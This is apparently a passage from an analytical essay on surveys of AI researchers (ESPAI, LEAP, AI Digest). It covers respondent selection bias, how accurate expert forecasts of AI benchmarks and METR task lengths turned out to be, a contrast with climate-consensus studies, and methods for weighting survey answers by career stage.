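| | Original list | Respondents to the first survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 40 | 37 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 |
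| Works at a leading AI laboratory | 18% | 8% |
| Has ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% |

As in ESPAI, respondents were slightly more junior than the list and less likely to work in the industry's leading laboratories. The last row is more striking. Effective altruism is a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its supporters worry about extinction from AI. Murphy and colleagues defined ties to it broadly and included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. The selection ratio for this group is

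(28 / 72) / (14 / 86) ≈ 2.4

Paul Christiano said that a ratio of even 2 for worried researchers in ESPAI would surprise him. LEAP shows that a trait closely related to worry can have a ratio above 2 in a survey of AI experts. The comparison is imperfect because some LEAP respondents joined through later invitations or recommendations, and because agreeing to monthly surveys takes more interest than answering one email. People with these ties are probably also rarer among conference authors than in LEAP, where policy researchers are the largest group.

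Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers by experience, age, ties to effective altruism and several other traits, and the main results barely changed. But these surveys were about technical progress, science and the adoption of AI. Reweighting could matter more for a question about extinction, where people with ties to effective altruism are more likely to differ from others.

### How the panel's forecasts had fared by 2026

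In late 2025, LEAP asked for predictions of the best score AI would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

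A reader of that post commented that the score came from only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct solutions and the median forecast for 2026 amounts to about two. Earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, although no single model had solved more than one. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but a difference of about three problems is a weak basis for judging a whole panel.

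A second test supports the same conclusion. In spring 2026, LEAP asked about the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% reliability, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic. About 84% of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had appeared within three weeks.

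In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens. Here AGI means outperforming very good professionals at almost all non-physical work. In 2024, ESPAI's respondents had given a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, even though HLMI also includes physical tasks. The more prominent panel therefore seems to expect slower progress than ESPAI's younger sample. The two surveys combine answers differently, and LEAP includes economists and policy experts, so seniority may not be the reason. But LEAP's early record does not support the idea that a more eminent panel would correct an exaggerated view of how fast AI is advancing.

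### What a mostly junior group got right

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a very different sample, the 421 people who took a forecasting survey by the website AI Digest. They were recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. The respondents were also far more worried than ESPAI's, with three quarters putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI above 10%. Critics of ESPAI might object even more strongly to this sample.

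| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
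| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The group was close on two of the five technical tests, too high on one and too low on two. It badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Some forecasters also had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the known FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was too low before the announcement and somewhat too high after it.

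These people evidently could make reasonable forecasts one year ahead despite their inexperience and worry. The most extreme among them, who expected HLMI by 2030, were about as accurate as those who expected it later. But the survey doesn't show that juniors forecast as well as seniors, because Epoch AI did not compare forecasters by experience. The volunteers also enjoy forecasting, and most students invited to take ESPAI may not.

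None of these studies reports accuracy by career stage. The tournament compared kinds of expertise, Steinhardt compared types of forecaster, and LEAP's published results compare professions. LEAP could make this comparison, since it records panelists' experience and scores their forecasts. If its 339 experts split evenly at ten years of experience, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about 0.3 standard deviations. To detect a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, like the one between the tournament's groups, it would need about 480 people in each experience group.

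### Why climate science is a poor model

In some fields, the more specialised people are, the more they agree. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman showed this for climate science in *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009). They invited 10,257 Earth scientists to take a short online survey, and 3,146 (31%) answered. 82% said that human activity contributes significantly to changes in average global temperature. Among climate specialists who had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change, 75 of 77 (97%) said so.

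For *Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (2010), William Anderegg and colleagues counted the climate publications of 1,372 climate researchers instead of surveying them. They took the names mostly from public statements for or against the mainstream view and from the author list of a major scientific assessment. Between 97% and 98% of the researchers who had published most accepted that humans had caused most of the recent warming. The unconvinced researchers had published much less.

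Both studies have drawn objections. The survey's 97% figure rests on 77 people, and scientists can interpret "significantly" differently. The other study relies on people who sign public statements, and they may not be typical of their colleagues. Its publication counts could also exaggerate agreement if journals make it harder for dissenters to publish. Still, the two studies reached nearly the same result using methods with different weaknesses.

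ESPAI shows no such pattern, because the result depends on how expertise is measured. Concern about extremely bad outcomes hardly varies with citations, seems to fall with years in the field, and, on the extinction questions, is higher among people who have thought more about the subject. Someone reporting what "the real experts" think could therefore choose the measure that gave the answer they wanted.

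The climate surveys were about the cause of warming that scientists had already measured. Specialists know the temperature records and the physics better than other geologists do, so their agreement is a sign of what the evidence supports. No comparable evidence exists about the effects of HLMI. Experts on HLMI can know the arguments better than other people, but they can't check those arguments against observations, so if they did agree, it might be because they had read the same books.

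On AI they don't agree. Murphy and colleagues measured this by splitting the variation in LEAP's forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' forecasts

The first part reflects how unsure each expert is, and the second how much they differ from one another. Across all the questions that allowed this calculation, disagreement between experts made up 51% of the total. For example, a quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving or helping to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. Experts disagreed this much on well-defined questions that will have answers, so there is little reason to expect more agreement about extinction.

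### Three ways to give experience more weight

The simplest option is to publish the results for each career stage separately. Readers who want representative opinion can use the overall figure, and those who put more trust in experience can use the veterans' figure. This requires no decision about whose views matter more, but the smallest groups, such as ESPAI's few veterans, produce the noisiest figures. Organisers should also choose the groups before seeing the answers, because otherwise someone will eventually pick a cut-off for the newsworthy result it produces.

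Another option is to count some answers more heavily. Giving four bands of experience equal weight would lower the share of concerned researchers in 2023 from about 58% to 55%, using the rough estimates for those bands from earlier. It would also waste information, because a few veterans would determine a quarter of the result. If group g has weight W_g and makes up a share s_g of respondents, then

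effective sample size ≈ number of answers / (W_1²/s_1 + W_2²/s_2 + …)

If the bands held 50%, 25%, 20% and 5% of respondents, the sum would be about 1.94. The 2,704 answers to the question on overall impact would then be about as precise as 1,400 answers from an evenly divided sample.

Few researchers have a forecasting record, which makes it hard to weight their answers by past accuracy, even though that sounds more objective than weighting by age or citations. Weighting by accuracy would also probably change little on long-term risk, the question people care about most. In the 2022 tournament, the more accurate participants held much the same views on it as the less accurate ones.

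Organisers could instead invite enough people from each career stage to get the same number of answers from each. LEAP similarly selects highly cited computer scientists within age groups, and it gives each of its four professions equal weight. Equal numbers of answers would avoid the loss of precision from heavy weighting, but there may not be enough veterans. If 10% of the 18,459 people AI Impacts reached in 2023 had at least 20 years in their field, there were about 1,850 veterans. At a response rate of 10%, inviting all of them would produce 185 answers and a margin of error of 7 points. Getting 400 answers would require a response rate of 22%, and probably larger payments or personal invitations.

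AI Impacts could then ask each group a few questions whose answers will be known within a year, such as scores on particular tests. With 400 people at each career stage, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of 0.2 standard deviations between any two stages. This would test Mitchell's concern about lost wisdom, at least for short-term forecasts.
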